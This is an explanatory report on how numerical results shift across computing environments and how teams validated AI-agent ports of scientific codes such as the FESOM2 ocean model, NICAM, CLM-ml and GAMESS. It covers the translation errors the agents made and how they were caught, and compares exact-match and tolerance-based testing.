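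Later researchers simulated many environments by adding tiny random errors to the arithmetic on one system. *A numerical variability approach to results stability tests* (2023) found that, on average, only 2.5 to 8.5 of the 12 bits in the processed images were stable, depending on the person. The low end is less than one reliable decimal digit. *Numerical Uncertainty in Linear Registration* (2025) examined the step that lines up a scan with a standard brain. For some people, the numerical variation was comparable to the effect of moving their head in the scanner. The variation depended strongly on the software. The SPM package was more stable than the other tools, apparently because it uses a different optimisation method.

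These experiments make it easier to compare numerical noise with the effect of a disease. Chatelain (2026), in *New preprint (bioRxiv 2026)*, announced a Parkinson's disease study that makes this comparison for FreeSurfer. The study introduces the Numerical-Population Variability Ratio, which compares numerical variation with variation between people. If the ratio is large, part of a reported difference between patients and healthy people may be numerical noise. Developers could use the same comparison to test a port, since a difference that is negligible for one brain region may be too large for another.

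### Chemistry scripts that paired the wrong files

The environment can also change a result without changing any arithmetic. In 2019 Jayanti Bhandari Neupane, Philip Williams and colleagues at the University of Hawaiʻi were using the Willoughby–Hoye scripts to work out the structure of compounds from cyanobacteria. These Python programs help chemists predict a molecule's chemical shifts, which are its signals in nuclear magnetic resonance. Chemists compare the predicted shifts of several candidate structures with the measured ones to decide which structure they have.

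The same Python scripts gave different results on different operating systems. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* reports the correct value, 173.2, on Windows 10 and macOS Mavericks, but 172.7 on macOS Mojave and 172.4 on Ubuntu 16, a version of Linux. According to ChemistryViews, the scripts read two types of file and relied on the operating system to list both in the same order. Some systems did not, so the scripts combined data from mismatched files.

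Each pair of files described one conformer, a shape the molecule can take by rotating around its bonds. One file gave the conformer's energy, which determines how common it is, and the other gave its chemical shift. Suppose one conformer makes up 90% of the molecules and has a shift of 170 parts per million (ppm), while another makes up 10% and has a shift of 176 ppm. The correct average is 170.6 ppm. If the script swaps the energy files, it gets 175.4 ppm, which still looks reasonable.

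In the Hawaiʻi team's case the error was less than 1 ppm, but Chemistry World notes that it could be much larger for other molecules. Whether an error changes the conclusion depends on how similar the candidate structures are. More than 150 papers had cited the scripts' original paper and might need checking, but not all of them had necessarily used the code, and the number with a wrong structure could be far smaller. The Hawaiʻi team released a version that sorts the files itself and warns of possible problems, and the scripts' original authors amended their paper in an *Addendum* (2020).

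### Judging an AI rewrite against these shifts

The shifts in these studies vary too much to set one tolerance for every port. A change of environment moved peak rainfall by 1.6% in one model and changed the outline of a small brain structure almost beyond recognition in another program. Each team therefore has to set its own tolerance by running its original code in at least two environments and comparing the results. For the NICAM port, two builds of the Fortran would provide that comparison.

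This comparison can be too lenient if the original code has a bug. The two EC-Earth 3.1 ensembles differed greatly in Antarctic sea ice, and a team that used that difference as its tolerance could have accepted a port with a serious error in the same region. Before setting the tolerance, the team would need to find out why the original code gave different results in the two computing environments.

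Three of these five studies involved a confirmed or probable fault of this kind. The chemistry scripts had a confirmed bug, the GRIMs team found one by changing the number of processors, and EC-Earth 3.1 probably had one. In the brain-imaging programs, Glatard and colleagues found only rounding differences between library versions. Three in five is not a reliable estimate of how often such faults occur, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprising failure than an uneventful move to a new computer. The Hawaiʻi team, for instance, reported on the chemistry scripts because it had run into the bug.

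A latent bug can also make a correct port look wrong. If an AI agent had rewritten the chemistry scripts and sorted the files, the port would have disagreed with the original on Ubuntu but agreed on Windows. A tester with only the Ubuntu results could have rejected a correct program. Uninitialised memory, as in RRTMG and CARMA, can cause the same problem. Running the original on a second system before translating it can show which outputs are unsuitable as expected results.

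None of these studies can show how often AI translators make mistakes. The source code stayed the same in every comparison of environments, so no constant could be miscopied and no term left out. The size of a shift would not give an error rate either, because a wrong constant in a rarely used routine may change the output less than a new mathematical library does. Estimating the rate requires counting the faults in a known number of translated routines, including faults too small to stand out in the final results.

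## Have AI-ported climate models reproduced their originals?

Four teams that used AI to port climate code in 2026 reported close agreement with the Fortran originals. The two large ports, of the ocean model FESOM2 and the atmosphere model NICAM, match the originals in averages and other statistics, but not digit for digit. Ports of the land-surface model CLM-ml and of a single rainfall scheme also agreed with the Fortran, in narrower tests. Each team tested its own port, mostly in a single configuration.

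FESOM2 offers the most evidence, because its team ran the longest comparisons and described its mistakes in detail.

### How the agent ported FESOM2

FESOM2, the ocean part of a climate model from the Alfred Wegener Institute in Germany, simulates the world's oceans and sea ice on a mesh of triangles, which can be smaller in regions of interest. Koldunov and colleagues wanted a version that could run on GPUs. Their agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, started from about 74,000 lines of Fortran and wrote about 20,000 lines of C. It then turned the C into about 31,000 lines of C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same program run on CPUs and on GPUs from different makers. The team committed changes to the C version on ten days and to the Kokkos version on seven.

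The agent first had to reproduce the model's arithmetic in an intermediate C version, then move the working code to GPUs using Kokkos. Either stage could introduce errors, but if the Kokkos version differed from the C version, the fault lay in the second stage.

The C version contains only the configuration that the team wanted to run. A run of the Fortran FESOM2 depends on many compile-time switches, settings files and built-in defaults, and the agent had often guessed wrongly which of them were active. The team also expected language models to handle C better than Fortran, because their training data contains more C.

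The most important instruction was to translate line by line and never simplify or improve anything. The agent could make only mechanical changes, such as counting array elements from 0 instead of 1. The Fortran was known to run stably at its production time step, so the team could treat any departure from its behaviour as an error in the port rather than a possible improvement in the physics.

Koldunov's earlier attempt to port the model failed because small "improvements" accumulated. One simplified how the density of seawater responds to heat and salt, which made the calculated depth of the surface mixing layer wrong. Another replaced a lookup table with a formula that gave values of the wrong magnitude. A third divided by a ratio of volumes instead of multiplying by a ratio of areas, which made the mesh visible in the simulated water properties. Each change produced plausible output at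 first and took weeks to find.

Another rule required the agent to quote the file, the line number and the value on that line whenever it stated what the Fortran does with a constant. It could not rely on memory, a rounded figure or a comment. The team added this rule after it lost several working sessions because of a wrong constant.

### How the team checked each stage

Koldunov called validation "the central requirement" in the abstract of a July talk, published in CLIVAR's *OMDP Webinar Series No.5 by Nikolay Koldunov* (2026). The FESOM2 team set a different requirement for each comparison:

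| Comparison | Length | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| C with Fortran | Five simulated years | Close long-term statistics |
| Each Kokkos kernel with its C version, on one CPU thread | Any call during a run | No difference at all |
| Whole Kokkos model with C, on CPU | One simulated year | Every byte identical |
| GPU with CPU | 20 time steps | Each field within a fixed limit |
| GPU with C and with Fortran | One year or more | Close statistics |

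For the kernel comparison, the team kept the old C routine next to its Kokkos replacement. When the check is on, the model runs both on the same data, records the largest difference and continues with the Kokkos result, so the check can stay on through a whole production run without changing the run's results. Each routine has its own copy of the constants, so a mistyped coefficient in the Kokkos version makes the check fail.

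The 20-step GPU test allows for normal rounding differences. A real error is typically about a thousand times larger, so the team could set a limit between the two. The team ran this test before every commit, with active sea ice, because an error had gone undetected on a simpler test mesh.

Other tools helped the team find the cause of a failure. One recorded selected variables after each of the roughly 17 parts of a time step, so that a script could find the first part where the port's values differed from the Fortran's. Another gave both versions of a routine the same input, because even a correctly ported routine gives a different answer if an earlier one has passed it slightly different numbers.

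### How closely FESOM2 matched

The C port and the Fortran original both simulated 1958 to 1962 using the same weather data. Averaged over the five years, their sea surface temperatures differed by 0.006 °C and their salinities by 0.002 units (root-mean-square differences over the ocean surface). In both versions the surface cooled by about 0.13 °C over the period, and the difference between them changed by less than 0.001 °C. Below 700 metres, the team found no statistically significant difference in temperature or salinity.

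The Kokkos version then matched the C version byte for byte on CPUs for a simulated year of 17,280 time steps. The paper's conclusion extends this result to the multithreaded CPU version, but according to its appendix, routines that add numbers across threads are not bit-identical. The match is therefore firmly established only for runs with one thread per process.

Byte identity with the C port does not show that either program matches the Fortran. If the agent had put the same wrong constant in both, every comparison between them would have passed, and only the comparisons with the Fortran could have revealed the error.

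On GPUs, the Kokkos version's results differed slightly from the C port's, with an average sea surface temperature 0.0001 °C higher after one year. Koldunov and colleagues say the GPU's effect is about 1,000 times smaller than the difference between C and Fortran. The published figures do not clearly support that ratio, since 0.0001 °C is only 60 times smaller than the 0.006 °C difference between C and Fortran. The two figures are also hard to compare because warm and cold errors cancel in the smaller one but not in the larger.

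Sea-ice velocity agreed much less well in the one-year comparison. The correlation between the GPU and Fortran versions was only 0.919, although ice cover and thickness both correlated above 0.9999. A correlation of 0.919 means that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 84% of the variation. The difference must have arisen between the Fortran and C versions, because the GPU version's ice velocity correlated with the C port's at 0.99978.

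Koldunov and colleagues call this the biggest difference but do not explain it. The cause could be an error in the ice dynamics or the normal sensitivity of ice motion to small disturbances. The two programs might also have recorded velocity in different coordinates, which would lower the correlation without affecting the simulation. A second Fortran run from a slightly altered starting state would show how well two correct runs agree, but the team did not report one.

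### The errors in the FESOM2 port

The most expensive error was a wrong constant in the formula that moves the model forward in time. FESOM2 uses a second-order Adams–Bashforth scheme, which combines the current rate of change F(n) with the one from the previous step. In its usual form with a stabilising offset ε, the scheme is

u(n+1) = u(n) + Δt · [(3/2 + ε) · F(n) − (1/2 + ε) · F(n−1)].

The Fortran sets ε to 0.1, while the port set it to 10^−9, which is practically zero. The difference changes the result of a single step by 0.1 · Δt · (F(n) − F(n−1)). If the rate of change F varies smoothly, this error shrinks with the square of the time step, so it was negligible at the short step the team used for quick checks. At the production step of 30 minutes, an instability appeared in the central Arctic after about 110 simulated days.

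A simple calculation suggests why it took so long and why it appeared there. Earth's rotation makes moving water circle, fastest near the poles. Without the offset or any friction, the scheme makes this motion grow by about 0.14% per 30-minute step at the North Pole, which compounds to more than a thousandfold over 110 days. With a 500-second step, the growth over the same period is only about 14%. With ε = 0.1 and a 30-minute step, the motion shrinks by about 0.6% per step. The full model has friction and many other processes, so the calculation can explain the pattern but not predict the exact day.

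The agent had taken the value from an incorrect code comment, and nobody checked the comment against the code for several sessions. The error came to light through the new rule about quoting file and line. A test of the formula alone could have found it immediately, because if the rate of change is 1 now and was 0 before, the Fortran multiplies it by 1.6 and the port by 1.5.

The second troublesome group of errors involved the halo. When FESOM2 runs on many processors, each one holds a patch of the mesh and a halo, a rim of points copied from neighbouring patches. Some Fortran loops calculate values for both the patch and the halo, but the agent wrote some of these loops for the patch alone, which left old values in the halo. The error doesn't occur on one processor because there is no halo, and on several it may appear at some processor counts but not others.

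In the worst case, the port failed to update two coefficients for the exchange of heat and moisture between air and sea. The sea ice then developed slightly differently on neighbouring processors, which therefore calculated different wind forces along their shared border. As a result, the sea-level calculation no longer conserved water. The instability grew with the square of the time step, so the model ran with a 500-second step but failed with an 1,800-second step, where the effect was about 13 times as strong. The team found the cause by refreshing a copy of each suspect field's halo and listing the fields that changed.

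The agent also tended to copy default values from the source code when the run's settings file, called a namelist in Fortran, specified something else. This produced a systematic bias in part of the ocean, which the multi-year comparison revealed. The team found several other kinds of error:

| Error | Effect | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Space reserved for a field that no routine calculated | The field stayed at zero until a later routine used it | A check that values were physically possible |
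| Wrong spacing when reading an array of water properties | A slope about 1,000 times too large, then a solver failure | The kernel comparison |
| Values for mesh points used for triangles, or the reverse | Wrong layer thicknesses | The records made within each time step |
| Sunlight absorbed in one layer instead of several | Surface too warm, water below too cold | Comparison with Fortran outputs |
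| An outdated copy of a field left in CPU memory | An error of about 0.4, against a normal 0.001, but only with active sea ice | Overwriting suspect copies with NaN |

Some of these errors were easy to notice because they caused crashes or absurd values. The field that stayed at zero was harder to detect because the reference version used at that point had also left it empty.

### A second FESOM2 port over 62 years

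The same group later had Claude Code, with the models Opus 4.8 and Fable, translate the C version into JAX (Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*). They checked each routine against the C version, allowing relative differences of about 10^−15 where a routine works point by point and 10^−12 where it adds many numbers.

The team then compared the complete model with the original Fortran, which could also reveal errors from the earlier port to C. The comparison tests that port only indirectly, because they had since added a different vertical coordinate, mixing scheme and treatment of ice motion.

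Both models simulated 1958 to 2019. Their average sea surface temperatures for 1980 to 2009 differed by 0.004 °C, and each differed from observations by 0.61 °C. Their sea-ice areas, averaged for each calendar month, were furthest apart in June in the Arctic, by 60,000 square kilometres (0.5%), and in November in the Antarctic, by 160,000 square kilometres (1.1%). The study compares ice area but not ice velocity, so it does not resolve the low correlation in the first port.

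The long run exposed an error that a five-year run would probably have missed. An earlier JAX version leaked fresh water through the step that balances the ocean's global gains and losses, and the only symptom was a slow drift in salinity over decades. Every routine had passed its own test, so the team looked for a fault in how they fitted together and found it by checking which conservation budget did not close.

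A much smaller difference remains in salinity. By the end of the run, the JAX ocean is saltier than the Fortran ocean by 2.9 × 10^−5 units on average, and the gap has grown steadily. That is equivalent to removing about 3 mm of fresh water from the whole ocean surface over 62 years. The difference has no practical importance for this run, but random variation would be more likely to make it rise and fall, as it does for temperature. Koldunov and colleagues note the steady growth but don't give a cause.

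### NICAM and its 100-member ensembles

Ren and colleagues ported NICAM more directly, without an intermediate language. Claude Code, mainly using the model Fable 5, analysed about 140,000 lines of Fortran and wrote about 35,000 lines of C++ with Kokkos. The port covers NICAM's fluid dynamics and seven physics packages, including clouds, radiation and land. It is shorter partly because the team left out options that its chosen configuration does not use.

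In the first level of testing, the team saved the inputs and outputs of each Fortran routine, ran the translation on the same inputs, and compared the outputs. A result passed if its relative error was at most 10^−13 or its absolute error at most 10^−12. Many results agreed to about 10^−15. The absolute limit is loose for very small quantities, since a value of 10^−9 could be wrong by 0.1% and still pass. The team made exceptions for some intermediate values that are very sensitive to rounding, but it applied the strict limits to the routines that used those values.

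At the second level, a person compared the whole model with the Fortran over 30 or 60 time steps (15 to 30 simulated minutes). These runs exposed the missing initialisation step. The amount of infrared radiation reaching the ground was consistently wrong, although all the physics packages had passed their unit tests. The full port had to reconstruct the surface temperature during start-up, but the agent had not translated the code that does this. The unit tests could not reveal the omission because they read the correct temperature from saved Fortran data.

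For the third level, Ren and colleagues ran 100 ten-day simulations with each version of the model. They changed the starting temperatures by random amounts of up to 10^−10 K and used the same 100 starting states for both versions. From the second half of each simulation, they calculated 59 quantities, such as energy budgets and global averages.

They converted each run's result, x, to a score, z = (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the Fortran runs. A score of 2 means the result is two standard deviations above the Fortran mean. When they scored a Fortran run, they calculated m and s from the other Fortran runs so that the run was not compared with itself.

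In both versions, 95.3% of the 5,900 scores lay within two standard deviations. The other 4.7% amount to an average of 2.8 of the 59 quantities in each run. If the scores follow a normal distribution, chance alone would put about 4.6% outside that range, or roughly 2.7 quantities per run. The median number outside the range was two in both versions, which is also consistent with chance, because about half of all runs should have two or fewer if the quantities vary independently.

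This is good evidence against a large error that affects many quantities, but the combined percentage is much less sensitive to an error in one of them. If a mistranslation shifted a single quantity by a full standard deviation, about 16% of that quantity's scores would fall outside the range, yet the combined percentage would drop only from 95.3% to about 95.1%. The team also plotted the scores for each quantity separately and found that the two versions overlapped substantially, but set no limit beyond which the port would have failed. It adapted the method from a test for the climate model CESM but did not use that test's pass rule.

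The ensembles used a grid spacing of about 56 km, and the team ran the port at 14 km only to measure its speed. The team reports one Kokkos ensemble, although the port runs on both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs with different compilers.

### Two smaller ports

CLM-ml, the 19,000-line model that Lahlou and colleagues translated into JAX, calculates how a plant canopy exchanges heat, water and carbon with the air. The agents translated the modules in order of dependency, so that each module could use finished versions of the code it called. The translations had to match the saved outputs of Fortran test programs to within 10^−4. These programs covered 32 subroutines in 10 of the model's 102 modules. Routines that depended too heavily on shared data could be tested only as part of the whole model.

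When the agents assembled the modules, they found mismatched array shapes and indexing conventions that the separate tests had not exposed. After repairs, the team compared the complete model with the Fortran version over 1,488 half-hour steps for one walnut orchard in May 2007, and reported that the two versions agreed. One month at one warm site cannot test how the model handles snow, frozen soil or a different type of vegetation.

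JAX can also calculate gradients, which show how much each output would change if a parameter changed slightly, and scientists can use them to adjust a model to observations. Getting the gradients right required fixing 48 bugs of nine types. In 17 cases the gradient was NaN, and in another nine it was zero or wrong. Agents fixed 81% of the bugs at the first attempt. Comparing outputs with those of the Fortran code would not reveal such bugs, because a program can calculate the right output and the wrong gradient. The team therefore changed parameters slightly, ran the model again and compared the change in the output with the gradient. For the parameters tested, the two agreed to within one part in 10,000.

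Some of the repairs also changed the ordinary calculation. The most common fix, used in at least 35 places in the code, replaced values below 10^−30 with 10^−30 before a division or a fractional power. This should normally have a negligible effect on the output, but it departs from the Fortran, so developers need to repeat the output comparison after making such changes.

An earlier presentation by Lahlou, Kudapa and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Translation Pipeline of CLM-ml to JAX*, listed long simulations and runs coupled to a larger land model as next steps. The later paper still lists coupling to an atmosphere model as future work and calls its parameter-fitting experiment a proof of concept.

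*Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* used a system called LAFT to translate the Kessler scheme, a simple model of warm clouds and rain. Qwen2.5-32B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each wrote a version. Claude Code repaired the Qwen version, so that version's success does not show what Qwen could have done alone.

The team compiled the same Fortran source in 22 ways, using compilers from four vendors and various settings, and got 15 distinct sets of results. They set the tolerance at the largest difference between any two builds. All four translations stayed within this tolerance for every output. The largest temperature error was 5.7 × 10^−14 K, which is one ulp for a temperature near 300 K, while the Fortran builds differed from each other by up to two ulps.

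This agreement is the closest of the four projects, but it comes from a single call of one small scheme on 128 columns of air. The LAFT team notes that rounding differences would grow in a longer simulation, and is now trying the system on larger schemes.

### What these tests could have missed

NICAM's ten-day ensembles could not have revealed an instability that appears on day 110. But the NICAM team's tests of individual routines would probably have caught FESOM2's wrong offset, because the error from multiplying by 1.5 instead of 1.6 is far larger than their 10^−13 standard. The short runs are a greater weakness for faults that those tests can miss, either because the faults arise between routines or because the saved inputs do not trigger them. FESOM2's freshwater leak and NICAM's missing surface temperature both arose between routines. The NICAM team found the missing temperature in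 a short run only because it affected the radiation immediately.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say their routine tests use a limited set of inputs and do not systematically cover boundary cases. They claim consistency only for the quantities they evaluated over ten days. They also found that the agent wrote code faster than people could inspect it. The port may have been easier than most, because NICAM's Fortran is well organised and stores most of its data in the same way.

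The FESOM2 comparisons lasted longer but included no ensemble. Koldunov and colleagues argue that a port to another language cannot and need not match the Fortran exactly, and that long-term statistics are the right standard. Without an ensemble, though, the comparisons don't show how much those statistics would vary between two correct runs. In the JAX study, they note that the models differ by about a hundredth of either model's error against observations. The difference, 0.004 °C, hardly matters for that comparison, but a small translation error could also produce it.

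More Fortran runs would answer the question and take only a modest amount of computing time. According to the JAX study, the original simulates 87.8 years per day on four CPU nodes at this resolution, so a five-year run would take less than an hour and a half, and ten more runs of the full 62 years would take about a week.

Another gap is that the long FESOM2 comparisons used the coarsest mesh, with a spacing equivalent to about 1°, while the GPU version's main advantage is on much finer meshes. For a finer mesh, the JAX study shows only that the two versions produce a similar-looking Gulf Stream in the second year. The team leaves measurements of eddies and currents to later work.

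Koldunov and colleagues describe their first port as a "strong worked example" and not a controlled experiment, since it involved one model, one team and one main AI system. They propose repeating the work with other language models and comparing the two-stage method with direct translation. They also say the port cannot yet replace the Fortran, because it lacks restart files and some of the physics needed for coupled climate runs. In the JAX project they keep the Fortran as the authoritative version and treat the ports as copies that have to follow it.

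The group has published the C and Kokkos code, so other scientists can test them, but they have to request the input data. Teams seldom write papers about ports they abandon, and Koldunov's first attempt is on record only because the second one worked, so four successful ports cannot show how often such projects fail.

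## When can a port be required to match bit for bit, and how is a tolerance set when it cannot?

Teams disagree about how closely a port should match its original. Koldunov and colleagues argue that bit-for-bit identity is neither attainable nor necessary when the compiler and the order of arithmetic change. Yet ForTress achieved it between Fortran and Python on all 17 of its benchmarks. A team that used AI agents to modernise the quantum chemistry program GAMESS rejected any file that changed a printed energy in the twelfth decimal place.

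Most of the disagreement comes from what each team changed. GAMESS had the easiest conditions for an exact match because the agents translated old Fortran into newer Fortran.

### GAMESS: the same energies to the last printed digit

GAMESS calculates the structure and energy of molecules. Its development began in 1977, and most of its million-plus lines still follow the Fortran 77 style. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents converted 12 GAMESS files, totaling 56,448 lines and 225 subroutines, to Fortran 2008. This code calculates how strongly the electrons in a molecule repel each other, and almost every other result of the program depends on those numbers.

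The agents were Claude Code sessions in three roles. One converted a file and wrote tests for it, one compiled and compared the old and new versions, and one checked the style. They also wrote and revised the rules they worked by. People approved shell commands and build settings, and each file needed two human approvals before being merged into the shared code. The rules forbade any change to the algorithm, including reordering arithmetic or merging loops. The agents kept 718 GO TO statements, an old kind of jump, where removing them might have changed what the program does.

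To test a file, the agents built a complete copy of GAMESS in which only that file was new. They ran the program's 49 standard tests and two extra calculations, then compared the output with the original's. A script discarded run times and machine names and kept energies, gradients and similar results. Any difference in these counted as a failure. The 12 finished files had no failures in 612 runs, and a build with all 12 also passed.

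Shen and colleagues compared printed text, although they call this a bit-for-bit match. Doubles near 37 are about 7 × 10^−15 apart, so two energies near that value can differ by more than 100 ulps and still agree to twelve decimals. The test is weaker than comparing every stored bit, but far stricter than an ordinary tolerance.

One serious mistake got past both the agents and the compiler. GAMESS packs four labels into one 64-bit word by shifting each label to its own position. The old code declared the array of these words as floating-point but used them as integers, and the agent copied the declaration. In the new version, the labels ended up in the wrong positions. Shen and colleagues do not explain why the same declaration had worked before.

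About 255,000 small synthetic tests across the project found no differences, because the faulty code runs only when a buffer fills up during a long calculation. The first standard test exposed the error, giving an energy of −61.29 hartrees (the atomic unit of energy) instead of the original's −37.17. An agent then selectively restored the old subroutines, recompiled, and found the faulty one among 38 in five rounds. It added a rule against this kind of mistake, and a search using it found two more cases in the same file. In total, six lines out of 55,916 were wrong.

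Any sensible tolerance would have caught an error of 24 hartrees, so GAMESS does not show that an exact test finds faults that a tolerance misses. But with the exact test, nobody had to judge whether a difference was small enough, which matters when nobody has read the new code.

An exact comparison can also pass because both programs contain the same error. For three files, the agents had built both the old and the new test programs without an option that makes ordinary integers 64 bits long, so the outputs matched even though both were wrong. The problem was discovered only when the team standardised the build settings and up to 105 pairs of lines in one file's output changed. The standard tests avoided this problem because their expected results came from a separate production build.

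The team tested on a desktop workstation and has not finished running GAMESS's extended test suite. The production version of GAMESS does not yet include the new files.

### What an exact match requires

The successful exact comparisons all controlled the order of the arithmetic, but they allowed different things to change:

| Comparison | What changed | What the team controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GAMESS, old and new Fortran | Style of the source code | Low optimisation level, no algorithmic changes |
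| ForTress, Fortran and Python | Language | Processor, mathematical functions, order of multiplication in powers, initial memory contents |
| FESOM2, C and Kokkos | Language and programming library | Compiler, options, number of processes, no GPU |
| COSMO, CPU and GPU | Processor | Brackets around every operation, few compiler rearrangements |

Zeman and Schär (2022), in *An ensemble-based statistical methodology to detect differences*, report that an earlier project made the CPU and GPU versions of COSMO, a regional weather and climate model, agree bit for bit. A program added brackets to every mathematical expression so the compiler could not choose how to group the operations. The bit-identical version was 37% slower than the ordinary one on the CPU and 13% slower on the GPU.

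ForTress shows that a port to another language can match exactly, at least on a CPU and for the inputs tested. Koldunov and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic if "neither attainable" means that no such port can. But plain Python usually runs such code far more slowly than compiled Fortran, so ForTress does not show that a fast port can match. Dai and colleagues also warn that a new compiler, library or processor would require new tests.

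Koldunov and colleagues have a stronger case when they call exactness "not necessary", because an ocean simulation can be equally good with different last digits. But exactness is valuable for finding mistakes, and their own team required it between C and Kokkos. A team could limit the slowdown to testing by building slow, exact versions of both programs and comparing them, then switching on the optimisations and testing the fast version with a tolerance.

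### Ways to make results repeatable

Compiler options that switch off fused multiply-add and regrouping make the compiler round each operation as the source code specifies. They do not make two mathematical libraries return the same results, and they cannot fix an order of operations that the Fortran source does not specify. *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* (Bianco, Ehrengruber and colleagues, 2026) describes this ordering problem in the weather and climate model ICON. The Fortran compiler could regroup operations, while the C++ code generated from the Python could not.

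**A fixed number of processes.** FESOM2's C and Kokkos versions matched byte for byte on 256 processes, but only when both used the same number of processes. That number affects how the program divides the mesh, and the division determines the order of global sums and of exchanges between neighbouring patches. Fixing the number makes a test repeatable, but the test can then miss an error in those exchanges (a halo error) that appears only at other process counts.

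**Reproducible summation.** Another solution is to make a sum independent of the order of its terms. Fixing the order itself can be expensive. *Reproducible Floating-Point Aggregation in RDBMSs* (2018) points out that, for database records without a natural order, it is as hard as sorting them. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) describes a method that cuts the numbers into slices and adds each slice exactly. One version works like this:

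1. Find the largest absolute value. Use it and the number of terms to choose a coarse unit, large enough that the whole sum is a manageable number of units.
2. Round each term to the nearest multiple of the unit, and keep the remainder.
3. Add the rounded terms. Every partial sum is a whole number of units and fits in the floating-point format, so no addition needs rounding and the order does not matter.
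4. Do the same to the remainders with a finer unit.
5. Add the totals of the slices in a fixed order.

On a computer that keeps four decimal digits, adding 512.3, 0.4567, 0.3456 and −511.9 in that order gives 1.200, while adding −511.9 second gives 1.202. The repeatable method splits each number into slices, each rounded to a fixed unit, so that every slice adds up exactly in any order. With a unit of 1, the first slices are 512, 0, 0 and −512, which add up to 0. The remainders are 0.3, 0.4567, 0.3456 and 0.1. Rounded to a unit of 0.001, they give second slices of 0.300, 0.457, 0.346 and 0.100, which add up to 1.203. The exact answer is 1.2023, so this result is slightly less accurate than the 1.202 from ordinary addition. A third slice would correct it to 1.202.

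Ahrens, Demmel and Nguyen, in *Algorithms for Efficient Reproducible Floating Point Summation*, use a binned number, a data structure whose slices have fixed positions, so the program does not have to find the largest value first. Another approach keeps every digit in one long fixed-point number. *Reproducibility, accuracy and performance of the Feltor code and library* (2018) gives its length as 4,288 bits for exact dot products of double-precision vectors.

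How much reproducibility slows a program depends on the method and the machine. *Reproducibility of Parallel Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient in Hybrid Programming Environments* (2020) reports that the reproducible mode of Intel's library made large sums almost twice as slow on one cluster, while another method took 8% longer on 512 processor cores. For a complete iterative solver, *General framework for re-assuring numerical reliability in parallel Krylov solvers* (2023) reports that the extra time stayed below 30% on up to 768 cores.

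Reproducible summation guarantees the same result from the same numbers on any number of processors. It does not reproduce the result of a plain Fortran loop, which would still be 1.200 in the example. Before making an exact comparison, the team has to add reproducible summation to the reference code too and check that this changes the reference's results only slightly.

**Verified compilers.** CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its C source specifies. Its floating-point rules follow IEEE 754, so it does not regroup sums or fuse operations that the source keeps separate. The proof starts from the C code, so it does not cover a constant that an agent copied wrongly. It also does not cover the accuracy of an external exp function, and CompCert does not compile Fortran. Other tools, such as Alive2, check individual compilations instead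 of proving the whole compiler correct. Dai and colleagues note that Alive2 has found many cases where LLVM compiled code wrongly.

### Absolute, relative and ulp errors

When a port cannot match the reference exactly, the team needs a way to measure the difference before it can set a tolerance. If y is the reference value and z is the port's value, the absolute error is |z − y| and the relative error is |z − y|/|y|. The ulp distance is the number of steps from y to z, moving one floating-point number at a time.

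An absolute tolerance suits quantities of a known size. A limit of 10^−5 is strict for a temperature of 300 K but useless for a cloud-water content of 10^−5 kg per kg of air, because a port that produced no cloud at all would pass. A relative tolerance scales with the value but fails near zero, as it did for CReSS's cloudcov kernel. An ulp tolerance also fails there, because 0 and 10^−20 are about 4.3 × 10^18 double-precision steps apart, although the difference may have no physical importance.

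Many tests therefore combine the two limits and accept a result if |z − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|. According to *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), the machine-learning library PyTorch uses this test with single-precision defaults of atol = 10^−5 and rtol = 1.3 × 10^−6. When |y| is below about 8, atol is the larger term, so these defaults would accept the port with the missing cloud. A better absolute limit depends on the variable, for example a small fraction of its typical size.

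Loose limits have hidden real faults. In vLLM, a program for running language models, a routine read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted some of its outputs. The routine's test set both limits to 0.5 in most cases, so an output of 0 or 2 could have passed when the correct value was 1. The test also checked only a small part of the output. The developers later reduced the limits to between 0.005 and 0.01.

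### How large can the error of a sum be?

For simple calculations, mathematics can supply the tolerance. Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2^−53 in double precision. A computer then returns (a + b)(1 + δ) for a + b, where |δ| ≤ u. In a sum of n terms, each term goes through at most n − 1 additions, in whatever order the program performs them. It therefore picks up at most n − 1 factors of the form 1 + δ. If s is the exact sum and ŝ the computed one, multiplying out these factors gives

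|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · (|x1| + |x2| + … + |xn|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

The bound uses the sizes of the terms rather than the size of the result, so it still holds when positive and negative terms cancel. Two correct programs can differ by at most twice the bound, because their errors can have opposite signs.

Suppose a program adds a million positive numbers that average 0.5. The sum is 500,000, γ is about 1.1 × 10^−10, and two correct double-precision programs can differ by at most 0.00011. If the port's loop stops one step early and leaves out a term of 0.5, the error is about 4,500 times the permitted difference, and the test fails. A relative tolerance of 10^−5 would allow an error of 5, so the port could leave out ten such terms and still pass. With a tolerance of 1%, it could leave out 10,000.

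The same bound is useless for this sum in single precision, where it allows two correct programs to differ by about 63,000. Rounding errors partly cancel, and if they behave like independent random errors with an average of zero, the bound grows with the square root of n instead of n. Shi gives a formula for the chance of exceeding such a bound. If that chance is at most about one in a million for each program, the permitted difference falls to about 450, which is still too large to reveal the missing term. The simplest remedy is to test a shorter sum. With 100 terms, even the worst-case bound allows a difference of only 0.0006, so a missing term of 0.5 is obvious.

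The square-root bound can fail when the rounding errors all have the same sign, as when a program keeps adding the same small number to a large total. For such inputs, the worst-case bound is the safe choice.

Shi built numoracle, a tool that calculates a separate error limit for each output of a GPU routine. The tester writes the intended mathematics and states where the routine rounds and to what precision. The tool does not fix the order of summation. Shi tested it on 13 low-precision routines from AI software. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code on each of two GPUs, and on one of them it caught 116 of 124 planted faults. Each of four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83.

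The gap exists partly because the right tolerance depends on the input. For one routine, correct versions needed a limit of 0.00625 on ordinary random data and 0.125 on rows of values close to zero. In another case, the usual comparison rejected a correct routine because the low-precision reference was 24% off. Scientific ports usually use higher precision, so their errors should be smaller, but their inputs vary just as much.

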